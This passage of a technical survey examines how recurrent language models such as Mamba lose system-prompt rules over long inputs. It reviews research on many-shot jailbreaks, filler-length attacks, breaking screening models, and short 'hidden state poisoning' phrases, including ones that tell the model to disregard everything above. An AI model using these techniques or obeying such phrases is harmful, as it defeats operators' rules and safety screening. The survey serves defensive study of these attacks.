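Language models fall far short of these limits. Each layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B has 4,096 channels with 16 numbers each, so N × D is about six times as large as for the model in the table. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave it between 15 and 160 facts, padding every input to 1,200 tokens so that only the number of facts changed. Its accuracy was slightly above 80% with few facts, but with many it could retrieve only a handful. Falcon-Mamba learned from ordinary text, not lists of random pairs, so some gap is unsurprising. But theoretical capacity is a poor guide to when a deployed model will start to lose instructions. Koren and colleagues saw the same decline in Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest model retained the most.

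Extra text can lower a model's score more than missing evidence does. On questions about documents longer than 8,000 tokens, Falcon-Mamba scored 18.4 when it read the whole document and 27.6 when it read one randomly chosen piece of 3,000 tokens.

In the phonebook tests described earlier, the state had far more room than it needed. The larger model, a Mamba-2 with 8 billion parameters, had a state of about 59 million values, while a phone number takes up 33 bits. Yarden and colleagues tested whether the model had failed to store the answer or had stored it but failed to read it out. They replaced the phone numbers with professions and trained simple classifiers to recover the requested person's profession from the state. The classifiers did worse when no word marked the relevant entry, so much of the loss happened when the model wrote the entry into its state.

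The copying experiment showed that better gate values could prevent this loss. When Yarden and colleagues copied values in the other direction, from the unmarked prompt into the marked one, accuracy fell to the unmarked level. When they multiplied the gates of the ten digits by a constant, accuracy was almost perfect with larger gates and almost zero with much smaller ones.

The marker helped because the gates otherwise react too late. With it, a classifier could tell from a token's representation that the token belonged to the requested entry after one or two layers instead of nearly ten. When the researchers corrected the gates in more and more layers, starting from the bottom, most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. In some of these, the representation already showed the token was relevant, but the gates didn't yet reflect it. Correcting only the gates helped about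 as much as correcting the whole representation, which suggests the gates were the main fault.

A system prompt also comes before the text it governs, so it may suffer from the same delay. This is an inference, because the study tested only lookups. It seems most plausible for rules about later content, such as a rule to ignore instructions in web pages. The early layers may write a web page's instruction into the state before deeper layers connect it with the rule. It seems less plausible for a rule to answer in French, which the model has to keep but doesn't need for sorting later text.

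The marker's effect suggests another weakness. The model stores text better when a sign of importance is right beside it than when the text's importance follows only from something much earlier. The operator writes the earlier part, but an attacker can put such signs next to their own text.

Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the delay comes from the architecture or from training that mostly rewards short-range prediction. If training causes the delay, the next generation of models might not have it.

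### Collapse beyond the training length

In the failures described so far, the model still works but can't find an item. Mamba-2 can also fail much more completely. Chen and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in long filler text and asked Mamba-2 models of different sizes to find it. All but the smallest model found it almost every time in inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even when the passkey was near the end. Exponential fading can't explain this, since it would leave the most recent tokens intact.

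The cause seems to be that the model forgets too little. In one layer of the model with 370 million parameters, three of the eight heads examined kept over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, they would keep about 69% after a million. These heads retain both the system prompt and everything that follows it, so the error term keeps growing. On inputs longer than those used in training, the mean and variance of some heads' states rose sharply, mostly because of a few channels with extreme values.

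Chen and colleagues then made the models forget more, without retraining them. One method multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. Another subtracted from the state everything that had entered it before a recent window. Both reduced the rise in prediction error on long inputs, although the first made predictions on short inputs worse. Neither would help an operator, because both also make the model forget the system prompt. After 100,000 tokens, the extra factor alone would leave less than 0.005% of the prompt's contribution, and the window method removes the prompt entirely once it falls outside the window.

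Chen and colleagues argue that these models fail to learn to forget because their state is too large for the training texts. As long as everything fits, a model gains nothing by forgetting. They trained a model on texts of 512 tokens and tested it at several points during training. Early on, it kept only the most recent tokens. With more training, its recall improved within 512 tokens but got worse on longer inputs.

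They then trained models of several sizes on texts of different lengths and gave each a million tokens to read. A model counted as having learned to forget if its loss never exceeded twice the highest loss within its training length. The training length needed for this grew linearly with the state:

T_forget = 5.172 N_S − 4.469

with the state size N_S in millions of numbers and the length in thousands of tokens. The longest input in which a model could find a passkey with over 95% accuracy grew exponentially:

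T_recall = 4.756 (1.365^N_S − 1) − 0.742

The table gives the values of the two formulas for three of the models.

| Parameters | Numbers in the state | Training length needed to learn forgetting | Longest input with accurate passkey recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 2.4 million | 8,000 tokens | 4,500 tokens |
| 130 million | 4.8 million | 20,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | 62,000 tokens | 258,000 tokens |

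The last column is less reassuring than it looks because the filler repeated the same few sentences, which add almost no new information. An attacker has no reason to use such repetitive text. The linear formula is based on a handful of models, none with more than 370 million parameters. If it held for the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from the phonebook tests, that model would need training texts about 300,000 tokens long.

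### Overfull or unfamiliar states

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, instead argue that the collapse happens because a long input produces states unlike any in training, which the model has never learned to use. They gave Mamba-2 models extra training in which texts usually started from the final state of another text rather than an empty state. A hundred steps, about 0.02% of the original training, prevented the collapse in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and five hundred steps extended this to 128,000. After the extra training, the states were larger than before at almost every position, so their size alone can't have caused the collapse.

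One of Chen and colleagues' own results also suggests that states can explode without the memory being overfilled. States exploded on an input that repeated a single token, which contains hardly any information.

The explanations overlap, since a state that never clears anything is likely to reach values the model didn't encounter in training. They differ on how much training a model needs, and the evidence doesn't quite settle this. Chen and colleagues also carried states over from one training text to the next, and still found that larger states needed longer texts. But they tested their models on a million tokens, a much harder test than 128,000. They also say the released Mamba-2 models had a training length of 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu say it was 2,048. The lower figure is probably right, since Gu is one of Mamba's creators. If so, the models found passkeys at up to four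 times their training length before they failed.

### Which failure helps an attacker

An attacker who wants forbidden help from a model needs it to forget the rule against giving that help but stay competent enough to give it. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested two related models on multiple-choice questions with four options, using inputs of up to 150,000 tokens. Falcon-Mamba, trained on at most 8,000 tokens at a time, scored 2.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and some of its responses weren't valid answers. Falcon3-Mamba, trained on up to 32,000, scored 24%. It apparently still answered in the right form but did no better than chance, a kind of failure that is much more promising for a jailbreak.

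Collapse helps an attacker who wants a system to stop working. Text planted in a web page could disable an assistant that summarizes the page, or a model that screens other models' output. If the surrounding software treats an unreadable verdict as approval, the attacker can get harmful content through just by breaking the screening model.

When a Mamba-2 model that forgets too little breaks down, some of its heads still hold the system prompt. There may then be no input length at which the model has lost the system prompt's rule but still works. Training the model not to break down could create such lengths. After Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's extra training, removing the early part of a long input changed the models' predictions much less than before. This is desirable for ordinary text, where distant tokens rarely matter, but a system prompt should still matter when it is far back in the input.

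However, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also trained a model with 780 million parameters specifically to find passkeys, and it did so perfectly in inputs of 256,000 tokens. A model can evidently stay stable and keep an early item if its training rewards this. It's less clear that training on ordinary long documents rewards keeping an instruction.

### Newer recurrent designs

Most of these experiments used Mamba and Mamba-2 models from 2023 and 2024, with at most 8 billion parameters. Delta-rule memories, the kind in Kimi K3 and recent Qwen models, should degrade more gently. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) proves that overloading one such memory can't make its values grow without limit, because its updates never amplify the old contents. Lookups in the overloaded memory return the best linear prediction from everything stored, which is a kind of average. If large models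 behave the same way, a flood would blur their instructions but leave the models working, which a jailbreaker would prefer.

In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several designs with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a single item hidden in a text. The table shows the percentage accuracy on one of their three tests.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
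|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 100 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 93.8 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 95.4 | 50.6 |
| Transformer | 92.2 | 100 | 0 |

The newer designs did much better than Mamba-2, but still lost about half the items at twice the training length. The Transformer lost all of them, possibly because of how it encodes positions, so failure beyond the training length isn't unique to recurrent memory. *Gated Slot Attention-2* reports a similar decline. On one task, a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters scored 94.3% at the shortest of four lengths and 0.3% at the longest. Yarden and colleagues suspect that the gates in Mamba-3 also react too late, but nobody knows yet because the available Mamba-3 models are too small to do the phonebook task reliably.

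Results from a larger model are more encouraging. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how well models predict scientific papers from beginning to end. An RWKV-7 model with 7.2 billion parameters kept improving as it read further, although a similar-sized attention model, Qwen3-8B, improved faster. Earlier RWKV versions fell further behind, which the paper attributes to their being trained on shorter texts.

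Good average prediction can hide poor recall of particular items. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compared four fixed-state models with softmax attention on predicting tokens that had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. When the preceding token differed from the one in the earlier appearance, the fixed-state models' loss was only 0.02–0.20 nats higher, so they typically gave the right token 82–98% of the probability that attention gave it. When the preceding token was the same, providing an exact cue, their loss was 0.52–0.85 nats higher, and they typically gave the right token only 43–59% of the probability that attention did. Following a list of permitted tools depends on this kind of exact recall far more than following an instruction to be polite does.

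## Many-shot jailbreaks and how they depend on learning from examples

Flooding a model with ordinary text can make it lose an instruction, whereas the text in a many-shot jailbreak gives the model a pattern to continue. This may succeed even if the model retains its instructions perfectly.

A many-shot jailbreak is a single prompt containing many invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the request the attacker wants answered. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a safety-trained model will probably still refuse after a handful of these dialogues, but a few hundred can make it comply.

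Anthropic calls the attack a special case of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. If a prompt lists twenty English words with their French translations and then a twenty-first English word, the model will probably translate it without being told to. In the same way, the harmful dialogues in the attack are examples from which the model learns to comply with harmful requests.

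A recurrent model's state keeps only a compressed record of the examples in a many-shot jailbreak, so the model's vulnerability depends on how well it can learn from that record.

### The 2024 study and its power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) presents the research behind Anthropic's announcement. The researchers had a model without harmlessness training write question-and-answer pairs, then shuffled the pairs and formatted them as a dialogue. Most tests used Claude 2.0. The tests covered dangerous or hateful requests, personality questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the model was supposed to answer with an insult.

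On the dangerous requests, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts in this test. On the personality questions, around 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final request if they were varied enough. Examples about discrimination alone couldn't get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. The model apparently learns from varied examples that the assistant answers any request, whatever the topic.

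Anil and colleagues fitted the results with a power law:

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of a particular harmful response after n examples, and E is the average over many requests. C reflects how unlikely the response is at the start, α sets how quickly further examples help, and K is a remainder that no number of examples removes. The table uses invented values to show what each constant does. Its percentages are typical (geometric mean) probabilities.

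| Examples | C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C doubled to 20 | α halved to 0.25 | K raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically zero | 0.005% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| 256 | 53% | 29% | 8% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 53% | 17% | 10% |

Doubling C only forces the attacker to use four times as many examples. Raising K permanently caps the probability, at 13.5% in the last column. Safety training mostly raised C and left α unchanged, so it delayed the attack without stopping it. Changing the format of the dialogues, such as by translating them, also had little effect on α. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they learned faster from the same examples.

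Ordinary in-context learning also followed a power law on six sets of questions unrelated to harm. This is the main evidence that it shares a mechanism with the attack. The evidence isn't conclusive, since quite different processes can produce power laws, but the faster learning of larger models also supports a shared mechanism.

Anil and colleagues also derived such laws in a simplified model of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They left testing whether real models use this mechanism to future work. Induction heads look things up by content, which recurrent layers do less well. If the attack depends on induction heads, a purely recurrent model might be harder to jailbreak with examples.

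### Later tests on attention models

*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested many-shot attacks on five open models released between May and December 2024. The table shows the plain attack's results on three of them, as the percentage of 520 harmful requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | No examples | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 3.1 | 31.9 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
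| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.4 | 34.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 32.9 |

These results don't show the steady growth found in the 2024 study. Eight examples were enough to jailbreak GLM-4-9B, and adding more made little difference, while attacks on Llama succeeded slightly less often with 128 examples than with 64. PANDAS itself, which makes the invented dialogues more persuasive, for instance by having the user thank the assistant for complying, raised the success rate on Llama to 74.2% with 64 examples, but the rate also fell with 128 examples, to 57.7%.

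Ma and colleagues suggest that models of this size may retain too little of a long prompt, or that developers trained some of them against many-shot prompts of particular lengths. If weak retention is the reason, a recurrent model might reach its peak even earlier.

They also measured the share of attention that went from each dialogue in a 32-example prompt to the dialogues before it. This share rose until around the 24th dialogue and then leveled off, which they suggest may explain the limited gains. But a model that attended equally to all earlier tokens would show a similar curve. In such a model, about 69% of the second dialogue's attention would go to the first, and about 98% of the 24th dialogue's attention would go to the previous 23. The leveling off may therefore reflect only each dialogue's position in the prompt.

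Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) present a more serious challenge to the learning account in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They placed up to 128,000 tokens of various material before each of 50 clearly harmful requests, mainly on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. Success depended mostly on total length, and it changed little whether 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples filled the space. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models, and even meaningless mock Latin worked.

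Some of these results are compatible with learning from examples. A long run of harmless questions with helpful answers is still evidence that the assistant always answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the models pick up a general tendency to respond. But mock Latin prose contains no examples of an assistant answering, so length by itself must have weakened the refusals in that case.

However, most of these prompts opened with a malicious instruction that gave the model a secret role. When the instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted, and success rose mainly near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened the refusals just enough for the role instruction to take effect. In a recurrent model, the same filler would also weaken the role instruction, which comes first, so this version of the attack might work less well.

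Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. As the learning account predicts, this version was more likely to comply after harmful examples and resisted attacks that used harmless ones. After tuning, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones better. Perhaps the tuning taught the model to recognize harmful dialogues without making its refusals stable over long inputs.

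All these models date from 2024 or earlier. A limited search found no many-shot results for models released in 2025 or 2026, so it's unclear how well the attack works on current systems.

### Remembering a rule without following it

Anil and colleagues' examples overrode refusals that models had learned in training. Such examples could also override a rule in a system prompt. A model might be able to repeat the rule and still follow two hundred examples of an assistant breaking it.

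Even without an attack, models sometimes break rules they still remember. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces a test for this called StateTrack-Bench. A user states a lasting rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and then asks related questions without mentioning the rule again. After 3 to 12 turns, the test splits the conversation into two copies. The model answers the next question in one copy and must restate the rule in the other. Seven models gave 875 answers, 79 of which broke the rule. In 70 of those cases (88.6%), the model could still state the rule.

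Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. Without it, the share is 27 out of 32, or 84.4%, so the finding doesn't depend on one model. The exact figures are less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent for GPT-5.4-mini. One table gives it a success rate of 98.4%, but in another its scores by type of rule average only about 89%.

In Zhu and Yuan's tests, the success rate hardly changed with length, at 90.9% after 3 turns and 90.0% after 12. In a further test of six models, it was 94.4% after 12 turns and 90.3% after 50. At 50 turns, the models could always restate rules about numbers but followed them only 79% of the time, and all five failures involved counting within the model's own answer. Some of what Zhu and Yuan describe as drift in behavior is therefore probably difficulty in carrying out a fussy rule, which a model might also have on the first turn.

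The paper names its seven models but doesn't give their architectures, and none is known to be purely recurrent. Qwen3.6-Plus is probably a hybrid, since the LMSYS post describes Qwen generations 3.5 through 3.8 as hybrids. It failed 6 times and could restate the rule in 5 of those cases, while GPT-5.4 failed 7 times and could restate it in 6. These counts are too small to show whether the architecture matters. The conversations were also far shorter than a many-shot prompt, and nobody in them was trying to make the model break its rule.

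### How recurrent models learn from examples

Recurrent models can learn from examples. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues found that Mamba closely matched Transformers at approximating simple functions and at language tasks. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) reports similar results for Mamba models trained from scratch. The token-dependent gate added little on linear regression but helped on harder tasks, such as learning decision trees. The survey *Visual Mamba* (2024) cites evidence that Mamba improves at language tasks as the number of examples grows, but struggles when a task requires retrieval.

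These results don't include a curve over hundreds of examples to compare with the power law. A model can match a Transformer with ten examples but gain much less than the Transformer from the next two hundred.

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In its basic task, a model sees inputs and noisy outputs that all follow one hidden linear rule, and it predicts each next output. The model has to pool the examples because each one is evidence about the same rule. A many-shot jailbreak requires roughly the same thing, because every dialogue is evidence about whether this assistant complies.

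Arda and colleagues scored models by how much their total error over all predictions exceeded that of the best possible predictor. They proved that for the simplest one-layer versions, the best linear attention weights all examples in a recent window equally, while the best state-space model gives older examples exponentially less weight. Over long sequences, the best linear attention's total excess error is at least 15% larger than the best state-space model's.

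This doesn't quite show that state-space models are easier to jailbreak, because the score counts early predictions, when few examples are available, whereas an attacker only cares about the last one. An equal average over all the examples would do better on that last prediction, because the rule never changes.

In experiments with practical one-layer models, a Transformer learned to weight examples fairly evenly, while Mamba-2 learned to give older examples less weight. When even weighting was best, Mamba-2's excess error was 1.9 times the Transformer's. When it was better to weight recent examples more heavily, the Transformer's excess error was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Changing the initial weights before training largely closed both gaps, so each architecture can learn the other's weighting but doesn't do so readily.

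Arda and colleagues also tested lookup, where the model uses a key to find an earlier item. As the number of keys grew from 8 to 128, a two-layer Transformer needed a width of only 10 to 24 to do well, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. In their theory, the width needed grows with the logarithm of the number of keys for attention, and almost in proportion to the number of keys for the state-space model.

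A recurrent model may therefore be good at combining information from the attacker's examples but bad at finding a rule the operator stated only once. These were small models on artificial data, though, and not every rule requires a lookup. For example, the recurrent state of the hybrids described earlier retained an instruction to answer in French.

### Whether a fixed-size state strengthens or blunts the attack

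Compressed recurrent memory may make a model more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks because the operator usually states a rule once, while each new dialogue repeats the attacker's pattern. The state can preserve what the dialogues have in common without storing them separately, and similar writes add up instead of partly canceling, as in the account of interference. The opposing argument is that a state can hold only so much evidence, so the attack stops getting stronger once new dialogues only replace older ones.

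A formula from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, helps to compare these arguments. In their one-layer Mamba, each example votes for its own label. The vote counts for more if the example resembles the question, and it also has a weight that depends only on the gates:

G_i = σ_i (1 − σ_(i+1)) (1 − σ_(i+2)) …

Here σ_i, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the layer writes example i, and each later factor is the fraction that remains after another update. The weights of all the examples and the remaining fraction of the earlier state therefore add up to exactly 1, ignoring the question's own gate. If every σ is 0.01, then after 100 examples their weights total 63%, and 37% of the older content remains. After 300 examples, the figures are 95% and 5%. Later examples can add almost nothing to the total, so the evidence saturates.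 But the examples gain exactly as much weight as the older content, including the system prompt, loses.

The same arithmetic applies per token. If the longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' work contained 256 examples in 70,000 tokens, each example averaged about 270 tokens. The table shows what a channel with a constant retention factor would keep of such a prompt. The middle column gives the number of equally weighted examples that would average out noise as well as the channel does.

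| Retention factor per token | Examples effectively pooled, out of 256 | System prompt left after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 7 | practically zero |
| 0.9999 | 73 | 0.09% |
| 0.99999 | 246 | 50% |

At 0.999, the channel holds so few examples that the attack might well fail against trained refusals. With 8 examples, only 3.1% of requests succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, but 34.2% succeeded on GLM-4-9B. At 0.9999, the channel pools more examples than the attack needed to reach its peak success rate on Llama, and it has lost nearly all of the system prompt.

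None of these settings keeps the system prompt while losing the examples. Saturation can therefore help a model keep refusing what it was trained to refuse, but it does little for a rule that exists only in the system prompt. For example, memory loss is likely to give less protection to an operator who relies on the prompt to keep data confidential than to a developer who has trained the model to refuse weapons requests.

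These figures are only a guide, because real models have channels with many different factors and gates that vary by token. Delta-rule models, such as Kimi K3, should also behave somewhat differently. They write only the difference between a new value and what the memory already returns for that key, so repeating a pattern under the same key soon changes almost nothing. With a writing strength of 0.1, the memory reaches 90% of the new value after 22 repetitions. It then can't easily distinguish fifty examples from five hundred, which would weaken the attack, and the redundant examples do little further damage to content stored under other keys. Varied dialogues would produce more varied keys and reduce both effects.

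A model could also learn not to write the attacker's examples into its memory. Li and colleagues proved that their one-layer Mamba can learn to ignore corrupted examples, even when these make up most of the prompt, if its training prompts contained similar ones. A linear Transformer can handle corrupted examples only when they are fewer than half of the total. Li and colleagues didn't compare Mamba with ordinary softmax attention. A gate that stays near zero during harmful dialogues would also keep those dialogues from overwriting the system prompt.

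The guarantee holds if the corrupted fraction of the test prompt is below p × l_train / l_test, where p is the corrupted fraction in training and l_train and l_test are the numbers of examples in training and test prompts. The guarantee therefore covers only test prompts with fewer corrupted examples than a training prompt had. An attacker could exceed that limit by writing more of them, although the model might still resist the attack. The proof also assumes that the prompt contains some correct examples for the model to learn from, and a many-shot jailbreak may contain none.

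### The missing tests on recurrent models

A limited search found no published many-shot test on a recurrent or hybrid language model. The search didn't check Mamba, RWKV, Jamba, Nemotron and the newer linear-attention hybrids individually, so results for some may exist, perhaps in a developer's safety report. The closest work it found was by Le Mercier and colleagues, and *CLASP* (2026), which proposes a defense for hybrids. Both deal with short phrases that damage the model's stored state, which can happen without the model learning to comply with anything.

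A useful test would have to separate the number of examples from the length of the prompt, since Kim and colleagues found that length alone can matter. Researchers could keep the total at 70,000 tokens, vary the number of harmful dialogues, and fill the rest with neutral text. They could run this on a hybrid and a Transformer with the same training data to see whether the hybrid's curve flattens earlier. They could also ask for the system prompt in a copy of each conversation, as Zhu and Yuan did with their rules, to see whether the model had lost the rule or only stopped following it.

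An even simpler check is to delete the first half of a successful 256-example prompt. With the constants in the first column of the power-law table, this would lower the probability of a harmful answer from 53% to 41%. In a recurrent model whose state had already saturated, the probability would stay almost the same.

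## Short phrases that overwrite the recurrent state

In hidden state poisoning, an attacker inserts a short phrase, from a few tokens to a sentence or two, that leaves a recurrent model unable to use information its state held. Unlike a many-shot jailbreak, the attack doesn't require the model to remember what the attacker wrote, only to forget what came before. The dominance bound given earlier shows that a handful of strongly erasing tokens could do this, but not that a trained model's vocabulary contains such tokens or that the model would lose anything it needs. Le Mercier and colleagues tested Mamba and Mamba-2 for both the tokens and the loss.

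### The RoBench-25 test

RoBench-25 is a reading test built from the abstracts of 120 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. For each abstract, GPT-5 wrote one question whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false". A person and a second language model checked the questions. Mamba came out in 2023, so it can't have seen these abstracts in training.

Each prompt consists of a target abstract, an optional attacking phrase, six distracting abstracts and questions about the target, in that order. An abstract averages 261 tokens, so about 1,600 tokens of irrelevant text separate the target from the questions. In some settings the prompt also includes a warning at the start or, just before the questions, a reminder to focus on the target.

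Every abstract is the target once in each setting, which gives 240 answers per score. With two possible answers, the score is

(accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

and anything below zero counts as 0. Each additional correct answer adds about 0.008. An answer that doesn't clearly choose "true" or "false" counts as wrong.

The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, a Transformer of the same size. Both were trained on the same dataset, have a context window of 2,048 tokens and had no instruction tuning, so their most obvious difference is architecture.

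Seven of the attack phrases are in plain language that any chatbot user could have written. Some tell the model to disregard everything above. Others imitate a system message or an answer in which the model reports that it has lost its memory.

### Scores with and without a phrase

The table averages the results over the seven phrases. The last two columns convert the scores into correct answers out of 240, where random guessing would get about 120.

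| Model | Reminder before the questions | Clean score | Average score with a phrase | Correct, clean | Correct, with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | no | 0.242 | 0.09 | 149 | 131 |
| Mamba | yes | 0.275 | 0.165 | 153 | 140 |
| Pythia | no | 0.033 | 0.053 | 124 | 126 |
| Pythia | yes | 0.058 | 0.086 | 127 | 130 |

Without the reminder, Mamba's score fell by 63% and Pythia's rose by 59%. With it, the changes were 40% and 48%. The paper's text gives a fall of 62% and a rise of 41% without the reminder, but the 41% doesn't match the scores in its table. The effect varied a lot between phrases. Without the reminder, Mamba scored 0.200 with the weakest of the first six phrases and 0.017 with the strongest, an invented report of memory loss.

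The seventh phrase had almost no effect on Mamba, whose accuracy in the corrected results was 59.7% with the phrase and 61.5% on clean prompts. An earlier version of the paper reported that the phrase took Mamba to 0 in every setting, and gave a 71% fall for Mamba overall. The zeros came from a scoring error, which Le Mercier and colleagues later corrected. The scoring program separated each answer from the prompt by counting characters. The punctuation in this phrase put the count off by one, so the program cut off the first letter of the answer and marked "rue" and "alse" as wrong.

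The mistake was easy to miss because the scale shows every accuracy of 50% or less as 0, so 0% and 50% look the same. On true-or-false questions, 0% is much stranger than 50%, since a model would have to tell true from false to get every answer wrong. The same error also made Mamba appear to collapse whenever a message had a certain layout, regardless of its wording.

### What 240 answers can show

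These scores are close to guessing, so it matters how precise they are. If the answers are independent, a score around 0.2 has a standard error of

2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 240) ≈ 0.063

which gives a 95% margin of about 0.12 in either direction. Mamba's clean scores are well above zero even so. Pythia's aren't. Because the score can't be negative, a model that guessed every answer would average about 0.026 over many such tests, and Pythia scored 0.033. Its 59% rise is a matter of two more correct answers.

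Two separate scores have to differ by about 0.18 before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Three of the seven phrases lowered Mamba's score by more than that without the reminder, and only one did with it. Some of the same phrases were also tested in a later search on Mamba, which gives a rough check on this estimate. One scored 0.217 in the main test and 0.125 in the search, and another scored 0.150 and 0.083. Comparing results question by question would detect smaller differences, since every phrase was tested on the same 240 questions. Some of these phrases probably do lower Mamba's score, but the percentages are much less certain than they look.

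Le Mercier and colleagues accept that higher clean scores would have made the demonstration more convincing. They reply that each score is an average over 120 different prompts, and that they chose models without instruction tuning to keep its effects out of the comparison. They also argue that the absolute scores matter less than the fact that the same phrases lower Mamba's score and raise Pythia's, which they think weak baselines can't explain.

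The reply about averaging doesn't help much, because the margin of 0.12 already takes all 240 answers into account. The contrast with Pythia is also weaker than it sounds, because Pythia was answering at about chance level before any attack. Even a phrase that completely erased its memory would have left its score about the same. The comparison can therefore show that Mamba lost something, but not that a Transformer wouldn't have.

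Better evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer of similar size, and two larger Llama models, none of which lost accuracy to any of the seven phrases. But all three had instruction tuning, which might by itself teach a model to keep using an abstract after a stray remark about memory loss. The best test would compare a recurrent model and a Transformer that had the same training, including instruction tuning, and that both score well on clean prompts. Le Mercier and colleagues also cite their results on Jamba, a hybrid with nearly perfect clean scores, which bear on whether attention layers protect a model.

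### Phrases designed to overwrite the first layer

An attacker who can inspect a model's internals can search for effective tokens instead of relying on persuasive wording. Le Mercier and colleagues ran automated searches for short phrases whose tokens overwrite the state of Mamba's first layer. They compared the state after the target abstract and the phrase with the state after the phrase alone. If the two are the same, the abstract has left no trace in that layer.

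The best six-token phrase reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the two states point in exactly the same direction. This strongly supports the first step of the theory, that a few tokens can dominate a state. The erasure is not quite complete, because a similarity of 0.997 still allows for a difference about 8% as large as the state itself, which a later layer could amplify.

A more elaborate search, which used the first layer's output instead of its state, passed 0.998 in every run, but most of the phrases it found did less damage on RoBench-25 than the plain-language ones. Overwriting the first layer's state therefore isn't enough to make the model forget. One likely reason is that each layer has its own state. By the time the phrase arrives, information about the abstract has already reached the deeper layers, whose gates may respond differently to the phrase.

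When the search instead targeted the size of the activations in one middle layer, it found a phrase that lowered Mamba's score to 0.117, below its score with six of the seven plain-language phrases. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that poisoning happens in two stages, first in the initial layer and then in the middle ones, and argue that the first search's failure therefore strengthens their account. It seems at least as natural to read that failure as a sign that the theory, which describes a single state, doesn't by itself predict what a whole model forgets.

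One optimized phrase did reduce Mamba to guessing, but it contained a reserved control token and also reduced Pythia's score to 0, so its effect may have little to do with recurrence. Mamba had also scored 0 with the control token alone, but only because of the scoring error, so its answers to the longer phrase are worth rechecking too.

### Mixed results on Mamba-2

Le Mercier and colleagues expected effective phrases to be rarer for Mamba-2, because each phrase must clear many heads at once. They agree that their results don't confirm this, although the results at first seemed to fit. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.117 on clean prompts with the reminder (134 correct answers out of 240), which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Of the seven plain-language phrases, three lowered the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, one made almost no difference, and three raised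 it, in one case to 0.267. The average over all seven was 0.133, slightly higher than the score with no attack.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then guided a search for new phrases. Given the phrases tried so far and their scores, it formed a hypothesis about why some worked and proposed a new phrase to test it. Of the 95 phrases tested, 37 scored 0, and all 37 imitated an answer. The scoring error doesn't affect these results, because the accuracies were just below 50%, not near zero.

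Chance alone can't explain the 37 scores of 0. If Mamba-2's true score was 0.117, a phrase with no effect would have scored 0 about 3% of the time, or about three times in 95 attempts. But the 37 zeros can't be used to estimate how common such phrases are, because the search kept returning to variants of whatever had scored low on the same questions, so many of the 37 are nearly identical. The cutoff at 0 is also fairly arbitrary. A phrase that leaves the model guessing would score exactly 0 in only about half of all tests, so a variant that scored 0.02 or 0.05 might be just as harmful. Testing the phrases on new questions would show which ones still lower the score.

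A model can also score 0 without forgetting anything if it always answers "true". Half of the correct answers are "true", so it would get exactly 50% right. An imitation answer could plausibly push a small model into repeating itself like this. Counting how often the model answered "true" after each phrase would show whether this happened.

### Erased memory or a learned reaction

The guided searches changed one feature of a phrase at a time, so they can help explain why the phrases work. Mamba-2 was very sensitive to a phrase's form. The table shows its score when the same harmless remark about the weather was presented in different forms.

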